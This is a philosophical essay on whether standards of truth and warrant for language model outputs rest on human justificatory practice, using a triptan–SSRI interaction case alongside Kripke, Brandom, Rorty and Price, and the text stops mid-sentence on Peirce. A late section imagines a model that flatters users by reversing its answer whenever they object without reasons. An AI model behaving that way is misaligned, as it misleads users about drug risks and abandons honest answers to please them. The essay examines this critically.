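# What grounds standards of truth and warrant for language models

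## The question and the distinctions it needs

People judge the text that language models produce with the words they use for one another's speech: true, false, justified, baseless. These words imply standards, and something must give those standards their content and authority. For human speakers, one familiar candidate is justificatory practice, the shared activity of making claims, challenging them, giving reasons and withdrawing claims one cannot defend. A language model learns its language from the written record of this practice, but it is unclear whether the model takes part in it. Some models now also learn from automatic checks in which nobody gives reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether standards of truth and warrant for a model's outputs must rest on human practice, partly because "rest on" can refer to several relations.

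### A claim about two drugs

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a patient on an SSRI, an antidepressant, may also take a triptan, a migraine drug. The model answers that the two interact dangerously because together they can cause serotonin syndrome, a potentially life-threatening reaction. That answer raises at least four separate questions.

Whether the claim is true depends on what the drugs do in the body. Orlova, Rizzoli and Loder (2018), in *Association of Coprescription of Triptan Antimigraine Drugs and Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor*, searched fourteen years of health records from the Boston area and found about 19,000 patients with prescriptions for both a triptan and an SSRI or a related antidepressant. In 30,928 person-years of exposure, they counted two definite cases of serotonin syndrome, or 0.6 per 10,000 person-years. Adding five possible cases brought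 the rate to 2.3. These counts would include anyone who developed the syndrome from the antidepressant alone, so if the records caught most cases, the extra risk from the combination is no larger than that. People have to choose the threshold at which a risk counts as "dangerous", but the number of cases doesn't depend on their choice.

Whether the model was correct to produce the answer depends on the task. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and told it to report only major or contraindicated interactions, so a true remark about a minor interaction would have been an incorrect output. Correctness also depends on the kind of utterance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial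 Intelligence*, separate assertives, which aim to represent how things are and are true if things are that way, from directives, which tell the listener to do something. "These drugs interact" is an assertive, while "Do not combine them" is a directive, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would judge by whether the means fit the end and whether the listener has reason to pursue that end. A model could be right that two drugs interact but wrong to tell a patient not to combine them, since a patient whose migraines respond to nothing else may sensibly accept a small risk.

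The third question is whether a reader should believe an answer on the model's word. Even when the answer is true, the reader may have little reason to. Ceylan and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's drug interaction alerts with UpToDate, a subscription database that grades such interactions. Of 726 alerts, 349 concerned pairs for which UpToDate listed no interaction, and only 80 concerned pairs in its two most serious grades. Ceylan and colleagues stress that ChatGPT-5 rated 323 of those 349 as "major", but this is less telling than it looks, because the prompt allowed only "major" and a worse grade, which the other 26 received. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises doctors to consider changing the therapy. A doctor who knows these results and trusts UpToDate should not believe an alert merely because the model produced it.

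Whether the doctor should trust UpToDate raises the fourth question, who may correct the standard. Ceylan and colleagues call the database a reference comparator rather than a gold standard, and they accept that a disagreement between it and the model does not show which is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an alert about the triptan combination in 2006. An American Headache Society position paper, *The FDA alert on serotonin syndrome with use of triptans* (2010), reviewed the 29 cases behind the alert. Ten met the Sternbach criteria for diagnosing serotonin syndrome, and none met the other set in use, the Hunter criteria. The society concluded that the evidence did not support limiting prescriptions of the combination, though it still advised caution. Orlova and colleagues later asked for the alert to be reconsidered, and noted that doctors had kept prescribing the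 two drugs together at much the same rate. Pharmacy Times' *Triptans and SSRIs* gives pharmacists the option of telling patients that the label mentions the interaction but that it is not generally considered clinically important. A regulator, a professional society, a research team and many prescribers have all influenced the rule "flag this pair", but in different directions, so a model trained on what they wrote has no single verdict to repeat.

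### Truth, warrant, standard and ground

A sentence's truth condition is how the world must be for the sentence to be true. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the usual pattern for stating one, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." He held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply a statement of this form for every sentence in it. The pattern does not settle what truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) explains that people who think truth is independent of us and people who tie it to what we can verify can both accept the pattern.

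Warrant is whatever makes it proper to believe or assert a claim for the purpose of getting things right, as opposed to being kind or making money. Philosophers disagree about what provides it. Some require reasons that the believer could give on reflection, while reliabilists require only that the process that produced the belief mostly produces true beliefs.

A claim can be true without being warranted. Suppose a program prints "dangerous" for every pair of drugs it receives. When a pair happens to be dangerous, the output is true, but a reader with nothing else to go on has no warrant for believing it. A claim can also be warranted but false. Suppose a pharmacist consults a carefully kept database the morning after a typist entered the wrong drug name. She is warranted in believing the entry, even though it is false. The triptan alert is a real but less clear-cut case. A doctor who read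 it in 2006 had good reason to think the combination risky, but later evidence made that belief doubtful without showing that the risk was zero.

A standard is a rule by which an output counts as correct or incorrect. One example is "an alert is correct if UpToDate puts the drug pair in one of its top two grades". Another is "an alert is correct if the two drugs together harm patients more than either does alone". The ground of a standard is what gives it its content and authority. The UpToDate standard gets its content from a list, and whatever authority it has from the evidence the editors used and the hospital's decision to rely on them. The ground of the standard about harm is much harder to name. Facts about patients' bodies are not enough, because something must also connect the model's string of characters with those bodies.

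### The practice view and three kinds of dependence

The practice view holds that human activity supplies that connection. Its strong form holds that standards of truth and warrant exist only within a shared practice of justifying claims. On some versions, this is because participants keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to. Without the practice, no output would be correct or incorrect, whatever the drugs' actual effects. If a model does not take part in the practice, the standards for its outputs come only from people who do.

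The nearest famous slogan is the philosopher Richard Rorty's description of truth as whatever our peers, other things being equal, will "let us get away with saying". He admitted the phrase was provocative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he moved back and forth between reducing truth to justification and a minimal view on which there is little to say about truth. The unqualified claim is still worth keeping in mind, because much of what people offer in its support would, if correct, establish only something weaker. The question involves three kinds of dependence on human practice.

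**Dependence in origin** means that a standard came from human practice. For example, doctors devised the Hunter criteria for serotonin toxicity, but doing so did not determine whether a given patient's muscles are jerking.

**Constitutive dependence** means that a standard consists in a human practice and so could not exist without it. UpToDate's category D, the grade for drug pairs where a doctor should consider changing the therapy, is an example. Being in category D is nothing more than having been put there by the editors, so before they drew up the list, nobody could be right or wrong about which pairs were in the category.

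**Evidential dependence** means that people need their own practice to tell whether something meets a standard. Orlova and colleagues checked the clinical records of 17 suspected cases against formal diagnostic criteria and found two cases under a conservative definition and seven under a broad one. Other researchers can dispute each of those steps. Nobody would know the rate without such work, but it does not follow that the work created the rate.

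People arguing about language models can easily confuse one kind of dependence with another. Someone who says "The model learned everything from us, so the standards for its outputs are ours" infers constitution from origin. But people also invented the Celsius scale, and whether a rock on a planet nobody has seen is hotter than 80 degrees doesn't depend on us. Another argument, "We can check the model only by our own methods, so truth is whatever our methods deliver", infers constitution from evidence. By the same reasoning, temperature would be whatever our thermometers showed, and we could never discover that they had all been reading low.

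The inference also fails in the other direction. Category D consists in editorial decisions, but a short script can look up whether a pair belongs to it without any debate among pharmacists. Constitutive dependence comes closest to implying dependence in origin, because something that consists in a practice cannot be older than that practice. But its content may still come from outside the practice, for example if the editors adopted a grade that a program had proposed.

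A defender of the practice view will object that the Celsius example already depends on a practice, since "hotter than 80 degrees" means something only because people use the words in a certain way. That may be right, but it is an argument about meaning and has to be made separately from the history of the scale.

### Four accounts of truth

How much of this a person accepts depends partly on what they take truth to be. On a **correspondence** account, a belief or sentence is true if it corresponds to how things are. The triptan answer is true if the drugs have the effect on patients that it describes, whether or not anyone believes it. It is still hard to say what correspondence is, beyond the easy cases where a simple sentence seems to share its structure with a simple fact.

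**Deflationary** accounts deny that truth has a deep nature. They hold that calling the sentence "these drugs interact" true is roughly the same as saying that these drugs interact. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot list one by one, as in "everything on the label is true".

According to a **consensus** account, a statement is true because people generally agree on it. Versions differ on whose agreement counts, what share of those people must agree, and for how long. If regulators' agreement were enough, a committee meeting could change the triptan answer from true to false even though nothing had changed in any patient.

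**Pragmatist** accounts tie truth to inquiry and action. C. S. Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would stand up to investigation however far people pursued it. William James held that true ideas are those that work for us in the long run. John Dewey preferred the term "warranted assertibility" and thought claims are neither true nor false until inquiry has tested them.

The consensus account makes truth constitutively dependent on human practice, and Dewey's comes close to doing so. Peirce's is harder to classify because it appeals to an inquiry that nobody will ever finish. Correspondence theorists deny that truth constitutively depends on human practice, but they can accept that warrant does. Where deflationists stand depends on their account of how sentences get their meaning.

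The philosopher Richard Kirkham separated three projects that theorists of truth tend to conflate: saying what makes a statement true, saying how people can judge whether it is true, and saying what people do when they call it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places pragmatic theories mainly in the second and third projects. If that classification is fair, a pragmatist who has described evidential dependence may still need an argument for constitutive dependence.

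### How a language model is made

Engineers first train a neural network to predict text, using an enormous collection of mostly human writing. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To generate text, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. In the next stage, preference training, human judges or models standing in for them compare outputs, and further adjustment makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Many developers then add verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem that can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or a proof that software can verify, and training strengthens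 whatever led to the successful attempts. In practice developers mix and repeat these stages.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models "do not track truth conditions" but only patterns in text, and that token sampling does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. This fairly describes the goal of text prediction. A model trained on both the FDA alert and the paper by Orlova and colleagues predicts best by matching each in its own context. A network might still learn something about truth because it helps with prediction, but we cannot tell from the training goal whether the finished network has. Their argument is weaker against verifiable rewards, because a test suite distinguishes a program that returns the right number from one that does not, however plausible both look.

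This combination makes the question hard. Text prediction gives a model about as much dependence in origin as a learner could have. Preference training adds the verdicts of judges, who belong to the human practice or imitate people who do. When a test or a proof checker gives the verdict, nobody weighs reasons in the individual case. A defender of the practice view can point out that people wrote the tests and chose the axioms, so the check has only the authority that people gave it. The natural answer is that people still do not control the result. If every expert expected a program to work and it returns the wrong number, the experts were mistaken. But a faulty test can reject a program that does exactly what its users need, and people then argue about the test, with reasons, and change it.

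The balance may also differ by subject. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask whether one notion of truth applies across all domains of conversation or whether standards of truthfulness vary with the subject. The same model may answer questions about sorting programs and about triptans and antidepressants. A computer can test a sorting program in a second, while research on the drugs required somebody to read patients' records and decide what to count as a case.

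## How a shared practice could fix what counts as correct

The best-known argument for the practice view starts from the way people extend words from old cases to new ones. Before a computer can test a sorting program, for example, somebody must settle what "sorted" means, including for lists nobody has tried. Doctors likewise apply "dangerous" to patients they have never met. Proponents of the argument hold that a community can settle how a word applies to the next case, but that nothing in a single speaker's mind or history could.

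### Plus and quus

The argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, restate it with language models in view. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5. By "plus", he claims, she has always meant *quus*, a function that works like this:

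- if x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y = x + y
- otherwise, x quus y = 5

Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what makes it true that she meant plus by the word "plus". If she meant quus, 125 is the wrong answer for her to give.

She could reply that she learned a method rather than a list of sums, which was to make two heaps, push them together and count. But she has only counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that gives 5 for bigger heaps. Any further instruction she remembers also consists of words she has used only a finite number of times. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Wittgenstein's earlier, more general point that if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any course of action would fit the rule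 under some interpretation.

A more promising reply appeals to her dispositions, or what she would say if asked. Long before the teacher's question, she was disposed to answer 125, and she was never disposed to answer 5. Barman and colleagues respond by asking how she knows that she has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. This doesn't seem enough, because a disposition could settle what she means even if she knew nothing about it. Kripke had better objections. She has no disposition to answer some sums, because the numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning a function were the same as being disposed to give its values, a boy who always forgets to carry would mean some other function by "plus", and all his answers would be correct for that function. Facts about what she would say also don't settle what she ought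 to say, which was the sceptic's question.

An engineer can inspect a language model's dispositions directly by reading off the probability it gives to each possible next token after "68 + 57 =". Suppose "125" gets 98 per cent and other numbers share the rest. If the model is supposed to be adding, the other 2 per cent is error. But we can't determine from the probabilities alone whether the model is an adding machine with a small fault or a device that has no fault because it isn't supposed to add.

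Barman and colleagues also tested open-weight models by giving them a written rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asking for every step as well as the sum. They used 100 pairs of numbers at each length from 5 digits to 35. Qwen3-32B got 90 of the 5-digit sums right but only 39 of the 35-digit ones, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct went from 82 to none. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

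In separate tests of plain addition, accuracy collapsed once the numbers were longer than those in training. Barman and colleagues claim too much when they take this to be what the plus/quus problem predicts. Kripke's sceptic would raise the same question about a model that had never got a sum wrong, because its record would still be finite. Calling 39 out of 100 a poor score also already assumes that the model should be adding. The experiments do show that a right answer is weak evidence that a system used the rule in its prompt, though they tested only models from 2024 and 2025 working without a calculator.

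### What other people add

Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues describe it, is that a way of applying a rule is correct because it holds up when a community corrects its members. Nothing in the girl's head has to determine that she means plus. When she says 5, her teacher marks it wrong and a shopkeeper refuses her money. People say that she means addition by "plus" once her answers agree with theirs often enough and she accepts correction when they don't. Somebody who had always lived alone would have no such check, so there would be no difference between what was right and what seemed right to her.

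However, humanity has only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, so the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from plus only for numbers larger than any of these. Defining the correct answer as whatever the community would agree on appeals to the community's dispositions, which face the same objections as the girl's. Suppose everyone who tries a certain forty-digit sum forgets the same carry. On this account, their answer is correct and any calculator that gives a different answer is faulty.

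A defender could accept that result and hold that no answer to such a sum is correct until people settle it, but that is hard to believe about arithmetic. The other option, which is closer to Kripke's text, is to say that Kripke never meant to identify correct answers with what the community would say. On this reading, he describes when people are in a position to say that someone means addition, and he gives up on finding a further fact that makes it so. This avoids the objection but weakens the conclusion, because the strong practice view needs constitutive dependence, and an account of when people may credit each other with following a rule is closer to evidential dependence.

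*Machines of Meaning* (2024) proposes a different solution, in which meaning grounds the norms of language rather than the reverse, and rules are models of consistencies that people find in behaviour. It is not clear that this helps, because plus and quus are both models that perfectly fit the girl's behaviour so far.

Even if the community settles what "plus" means, it doesn't follow that the community settles what 68 plus 57 is. Once the word means addition, the answer is 125, even if everyone is tired and says 115. Kripke's argument is the argument about meaning that a defender of the practice view needed in the Celsius example. If it succeeds, a claim's meaning depends constitutively on practice, and its truth also depends on the world.

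Barman and colleagues say that an ongoing practice holds people to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. This describes benchmarks accurately, but it fits models in use less well, since users object to the models' answers every day and developers can use those objections in later training.

### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars came to the practice of giving reasons by asking what knowledge is. In 1956 he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it.

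Sellars thought reliability was not enough for knowledge, and a thermometer shows why. Even if it reads 39.2 whenever a patient's temperature is 39.2, it can't give a reason for the reading, recognize that 39.2 rules out 36.5, or withdraw the reading when a nurse finds that it was lying next to a heater. The nurse can do all of these things, so she has knowledge, and the thermometer is part of her evidence. For Sellars, even a simple report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker is reliable about green things and knows that she is, so that she could offer her reliability as a reason.

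Reliabilists reject this demanding requirement, which seems to rule out knowledge in animals and infants. It also applies only to warrant, not truth, since the thermometer's reading can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the thermometer knows anything.

Robert Brandom, Sellars's former colleague, developed the thought into a theory of meaning called inferentialism, which holds that a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". It lights up for cats and doorknobs but not for dogs or window shades. Someone with the wand could label things "grivey" without ever making a mistake, but she wouldn't be describing them or know what she had found out about them, because nothing follows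 from a thing's being grivey.

A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things is in the same position. It doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over. People can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, but only as they could from a photocell. When a person says that the traffic light is red, listeners can also use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning.

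By this measure, a language model has the half of the skill that the parrot lacks. Asked what follows from a thing's being red, it will write that the thing is coloured and is not green all over. But a text-only model can't respond to red things in view, which the parrot can do. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, accept that text-only models may not fit Brandom's version of the theory, which makes room for perception, and suggest that models which also take images could.

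So the parrot example alone does not exclude models. A critic must also claim that a model writes down the consequences without grasping them. Brandom explains grasp as know-how, the practical ability to tell what follows from what, rather than as an inner feeling of understanding. He also describes the activity in which people exercise this ability.

### Keeping score

On Brandom's account, making a claim means taking on a **commitment** to it and to whatever follows from it. The speaker may or may not have **entitlement** to the claim, which is roughly permission to hold it given her reasons. Two claims are **incompatible** if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Listeners can challenge a claim, and the speaker then has to give a reason, point to somebody else who can, or withdraw it. Each participant keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom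 calls **scorekeeping**.

Suppose Ana, a pharmacist, is talking to Ben, a doctor, about triptans and SSRIs. The middle column below gives the score Ben keeps for Ana. The last column puts a language model in her place.

| Move | Ben's score for Ana | With a model in Ana's place |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that serotonin syndrome is common among people who take both drugs. | She is committed to the claim and to its consequence, that Ben's patient would run a high risk. Ben treats her as entitled for now. | The model produces the claim. **Disputed:** whether it is committed to anything. |
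| Ben asks why he should believe that. | She is still committed, but her entitlement is in doubt. | Ben can ask the model in the same words. **Disputed:** whether it owes him a reason. |
| Ana cites the FDA's 2006 alert. | She is entitled again. She is also committed to the alert's being good evidence. | The model cites the alert. **Disputed:** whether the alert is its reason or only a likely continuation. |
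| Ben cites the search of health records by Orlova and colleagues, which found very few cases. Ana accepts the figures. | She is committed to two incompatible claims, so she is entitled to neither. | The model writes that the figures conflict with its earlier answer. **Disputed:** whether it has lost an entitlement that it once had. |
| Ana takes back her claim and says that the risk is small. | The old claim and its consequence come off the score. She is committed to the new claim, and the figures entitle her to it. | The model writes that it was wrong. **Disputed:** whether it had a commitment to withdraw. |

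Current models can produce every move in the table. None of the disputed entries is about the wording of an output.

There is no official scorer. Suppose Carla, who is listening, thinks that doctors often miss mild serotonin syndrome and so never record it. She will not treat Ben's figures as settling the matter, and she will keep a different score for Ana. One of them may be mistaken, but we cannot tell from the scorekeeping described so far what the mistake would be. Brandom needs more than agreement among scorekeepers to explain it.

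Ben can also apply parts of the scheme to a text without deciding whether its author has any standing. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's terms to passages worded more strongly than their evidence supports. A reader who takes such a passage at face value will treat the overstated claim as a warranted premise and carry the error into further conclusions, for which the writer never has to answer. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, turns to commitment and accountability for another reason. A model's words may refer to the right things but describe them falsely, so explaining how the words refer will not explain whether the description is true.

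### Whether models take part

Mirco Sambrotta (2026) thinks that a model has no commitments. His *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* defends and extends the article named in its title, which he reads as arguing that models do not understand language because they stand outside the practices that constitute the space of reasons. He relies on Brandom's criticism that *regularism*, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way, cannot distinguish someone bound by a rule from someone whose behaviour happens to match it. Sambrotta argues that models have only the regularities, because training teaches them which words tend to follow which. Children, by contrast, learn from adults who, in correcting them, treat them as having committed themselves to something and as answerable for it.

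The criticism of regularism seems right, but it applies to humans too, because regular patterns of neural firing don't constitute a norm either. If no regularity does, then it doesn't matter that a model's regularities are statistical, and what sets the child apart must be how adults treat her. Sambrotta's picture of training is also incomplete. He lists QLoRA as one of three fine-tuning methods that introduce correction, but it is a way of saving memory and involves no particular kind of feedback. He doesn't discuss verifiable rewards, such as those for passing a test suite. He could reply that running a test suite is not a way of treating the model as answerable for anything. That is true, but it is again a fact about how the model is treated rather than what it can do.

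Better performance wouldn't change Sambrotta's view. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on the rules of small invented languages and found some evidence of rule-following in every model on every rule except the hardest. Sambrotta already grants that outputs can match a rule very closely, so he could accept these results and call them more conformity. In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) located the obstacle in the machines themselves, arguing that people cannot hold a model responsible because it cannot appreciate punishment or reward.

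Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist, argues in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that models are excluded by their position alone. He says three conditions hold however capable a model becomes: only the human receiver enforces correctness, only humans bear accountability, and a model's output is a candidate move that gains "discursive standing" only if humans take it up. On his account, to undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction what they do and where they bear the consequences. He calls this criterion "not behavioral but positional" and accepts that no behavioural evidence could meet it.

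Other writers think inferentialism suits models well. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning arises from *conceptual role*, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. This view resembles Brandom's theory without the social part. It has no scorekeepers, so it doesn't include the status that Sambrotta and Fenoglio deny to models.

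Arai and Tsugawa stay closer to Brandom. They point to material inferences, which people accept without any formal rule, such as "this is an apple, so it is a fruit". Formal logic would need the added premise that all apples are fruit, but models learn such inferences from text without anyone programming the premise in. Arai and Tsugawa observe that Brandom explains language through public norms rather than private intentions, so someone who accepts his theory can apply it to a model without first settling whether the model has a mind. They look to preference training for the normative side and propose a consensus theory of truth for models.

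The point about intentions is good and removes a common reason for excluding models. The appeal to material inference is less persuasive, because Sambrotta agrees that models reproduce patterns of inference but denies that anything binds them to those patterns. Preference training does not obviously answer his objection. The judges' verdicts change what the model will probably write, but in the "plus" example, a change in someone's dispositions was not enough to make the word mean addition.

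We can examine what the exclusion rests on by supposing that Ben had the whole conversation by text message and later learned that a model wrote Ana's half. The transcript and the reasons in it are the same. But if Ben opens a new conversation the next day, the model may repeat the claim that the syndrome is common, unless its developer has given it a memory of the retraction. People would soon stop relying on a pharmacist who kept repeating claims she had taken back.

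Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for a similar weakness within a conversation. He took one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and stipulated an empirical finding that clashed with one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that current models' explanations are tools within the human space of reasons and not yet clear participants in it. One answer from one model is slight evidence, but it is evidence about what a model does, and a model that withdrew claims cleanly and kept to its withdrawals would count against his conclusion.

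Nothing of the kind would count against Fenoglio's view, because he excludes models on the basis of a status that people withhold from them. This need not be a flaw. Knowing how to witness signatures doesn't make someone a notary. But a notary's status comes from a law, and people can ask whether the law draws the line in the right place. Fenoglio draws his line using Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule. The same holds for an isolated human being, and a model that exchanges messages with people who correct it is not isolated. Fenoglio therefore needs a further reason why only the human in that conversation can have standing. His best candidate is that only the human bears consequences, but people could change the arrangements that make this so, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position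 in the practice.

Much less follows for the standards that apply to a model's outputs. Fenoglio agrees that people can assess an output as wrong even though the model undertook no commitment. When Ben checks the claim about serotonin syndrome against the patients' records, it matches them equally badly whether Ana or a model produced it. So someone can hold the practice view and deny that models take part in the practice, because the human participants would be enough to supply the standards.

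The exclusion can't be used to argue for the practice view, though, because Fenoglio's first condition already assumes that view. A model might write a program at night that fails an automatic test before anyone wakes up. People wrote the test, which shows only dependence in origin, and they will read the result in the morning, which shows only evidential dependence. To show that what makes the program wrong is something people do, Fenoglio would have to argue that the test has a definite meaning for new inputs only because a community goes on using it in a certain way. He would then have to answer the sceptic about the community's own record of use, which is also finite.

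## Whether truth is more than agreement

Ben and Carla kept different scores for Ana, and one of them may have been mistaken. Most naturally, that means the mistaken scorer had the facts wrong. Richard Rorty thought this added nothing useful to saying that the scorer couldn't justify the score, or wouldn't be able to justify it to a better-informed audience. If he was right, people who assess a model's outputs need only ask whether the outputs can be defended when challenged.

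### Rorty's argument

Rorty started from the pragmatist rule that if a distinction makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy. Suppose a doctor resolves to believe only what is true about triptans and SSRIs. She reads the studies, checks how the researchers counted cases and asks colleagues for objections. She would do the same if she resolved to believe only what she could justify to competent colleagues. She can't skip the studies and compare her belief directly with what happens in patients' bodies. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, traces this last point to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that only another belief can count as a reason for a belief. Rorty concluded that truth is not a goal of inquiry beyond justification.

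He did not think that "true" and "justified" mean the same thing. He took the remark that a justified belief may not be true as a warning that a later audience might raise an objection nobody had thought of yet.

Rorty also had a more ambitious argument, which Lightbody quotes in *Letting the Truth Out*: truth is a property of sentences, sentences depend on vocabularies, and people make vocabularies, so people make truths. Like the argument about the Celsius scale, this infers what something consists of from where it came from. A vocabulary that lets people say a risk is high also lets them say it is not high, and inventing the vocabulary doesn't settle which sentence is true.

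The argument about practice is harder to answer, because the doctor would behave the same way under either resolution. But it covers only the case of one person deciding what to believe. A norm of truth might still affect how people treat each other once they have decided.

### Speakers without a norm of truth

That is the reply of the philosopher Huw Price, who accepts Rorty's rule and argues that a norm of truth passes it. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, restates an argument that he first presented in 1999, with Rorty in the room. He distinguishes three norms for making assertions:

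- **Subjective assertibility:** it is wrong to assert something you don't believe.
- **Personal warranted assertibility:** it is wrong to assert something for which you lack adequate grounds by your own lights.
- **Truth:** if the risk is not high, it is wrong to assert that it is high, and others have a reason to object even if you were sincere and had good grounds.

To show what the third norm does, Price imagines a community that has only the first two. He calls its members Mo'ans, after the "merely opinionated assertions" they make. Suppose Ana and Ben are Mo'ans. Ana says the risk is high and cites the alert, while Ben says it is low and cites the health records. Each can see that the other is sincere and has grounds, so neither has anything to object to. They treat their difference like that between two diners who order different dishes. Agreement matters just as little to them, since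 a Mo'an who says "same here" only reports having the same opinion.

Real speakers take a disagreement about the risk as a sign that somebody is wrong, which gives them a reason to argue, look for more evidence and perhaps change their minds. Without the third norm, Price says, conversation would be a "mere roll call of individual opinion". People suspend the norm for some subjects. If Ana prefers strawberry ice cream and Ben prefers chocolate, neither thinks the other is wrong. Price takes these no-fault disagreements as exceptions that show the norm applies elsewhere.

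Knowles distinguishes two replies by Rorty. One was that people argue when the outcome affects what they will do together, and that they would argue about ice cream too if the manufacturer decided to make only one flavour. Price answered that people also argue about philosophy, where no joint action depends on the result, and about whether a given question matters for joint action. Price's answer seems right, because Ana and Ben could disagree about what caused a patient's death in 1950, and each would think the other mistaken even though no treatment would change.

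Rorty also replied that Mo'ans are impossible. He argued that people learn to justify claims to themselves by learning to justify them to others, so creatures that never tried to correct each other would not be making assertions. Price thinks this helps his case, because if removing the third norm removes assertion altogether, the norm makes a very large difference to practice. He now describes the Mo'ans as an "imaginary genealogy", Bernard Williams's term for a fictional history that shows what a concept does for the people who have it.

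Two of Rorty's defenders, David Macarthur and Michael Bacon, say that Price underestimates what communal justification can do, because even someone who meets all her community's standards is under pressure to revise her view when better information or methods appear. Knowles objects that this doesn't explain why people censure each other over drug risks but not over ice cream. The word "better" also raises a difficulty. If better methods are those more likely to get things right, truth is again a separate norm. If they are those more likely to win over later audiences, a persuasive enough speaker could improve a method just by talking people into it.

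Knowles also raises a problem for Price, building on an objection by the philosopher Paul Showler. Price doesn't think that truth is correspondence to reality or any other substantial property. He explains the third norm by its function, which is to make people notice disagreements and try to resolve them. Knowles argues that if Ana learned that this was the only reason she regards Ben as mistaken, she would lose her commitment to censuring him, and little would then separate Price from Rorty. Price could answer that arguing is useful because it helps people track their surroundings. But he would then have to distinguish subjects in which there is something to track from subjects in which there isn't, which he has always refused to do.

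The line is a serious problem for Price, because he wants one account for all kinds of talk. It is much less of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether the truth of claims about drugs depends on more than agreement. The third norm may well depend constitutively on practice, since it binds Ana and Ben only because speakers hold each other to it. But which claims it rules out for Ana depends on how many patients become ill.

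### A model that always gives way

Suppose a model tells a user that serotonin syndrome is rare among people who take a certain pair of drugs. The user says this is wrong but gives no reason, and the model apologises and says the syndrome is common. A second user words the question differently and is told that the syndrome is common. When this user also objects without giving a reason, the model apologises and says it is rare. Preference training can encourage this behaviour, because the judges who rate responses often like agreement.

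It is hard to fault the model under the first two norms. If we grant that it has beliefs and take them to be whatever it would currently say, it is always sincere. It may also have grounds for each new answer, because users sometimes know more than it does, so an objection is some evidence. A Mo'an would have kept her own opinion and left Ben with his, while the model adopts the user's opinion, but in neither case does anyone have to find out who is wrong.

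The model does write "I was wrong", which no Mo'an would say. But it writes this to both users, so at least one apology is for an answer that was not wrong. Each user is content with the final answer, so if a claim only had to satisfy its present audience, the model would have succeeded twice. Rorty could rightly say that an audience containing both users would object. But it would object because the same syndrome can't be both common and rare in the same patients, and wording that pleased both users would not remove that contradiction.

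A model is sometimes right to give way when a user disagrees. If the model had answered "common" and the first user had cited the study by Orlova and colleagues, the model should have changed its answer. So a tester would want to know whether the model yields to a bare "no" as readily as to evidence, and whether it abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones. The second comparison requires knowing which answers were right, and the tester can't learn that from the users' satisfaction.

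### Agreement under better conditions

C. S. Peirce, Hilary Putnam and Jürgen Habermas each tied truth to agreement under better conditions, though they differed on which conditions had to improve. Few philosophers who tie truth to agreement have equated it with whatever the people in a conversation happen to accept.

In 1878 Peirce described the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. This explains how everyone can be wrong today, since further inquiry may change their opinions. Peirce also thought that inquirers would converge because something independent of their opinions keeps acting on them. But the evidence they need can be lost. Suppose a patient died in 1998 after taking both drugs, nobody took a blood sample, and the hospital has shredded her notes. Either she had serotonin syndrome or she didn't, but further investigation may never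 bring people to agree on which.

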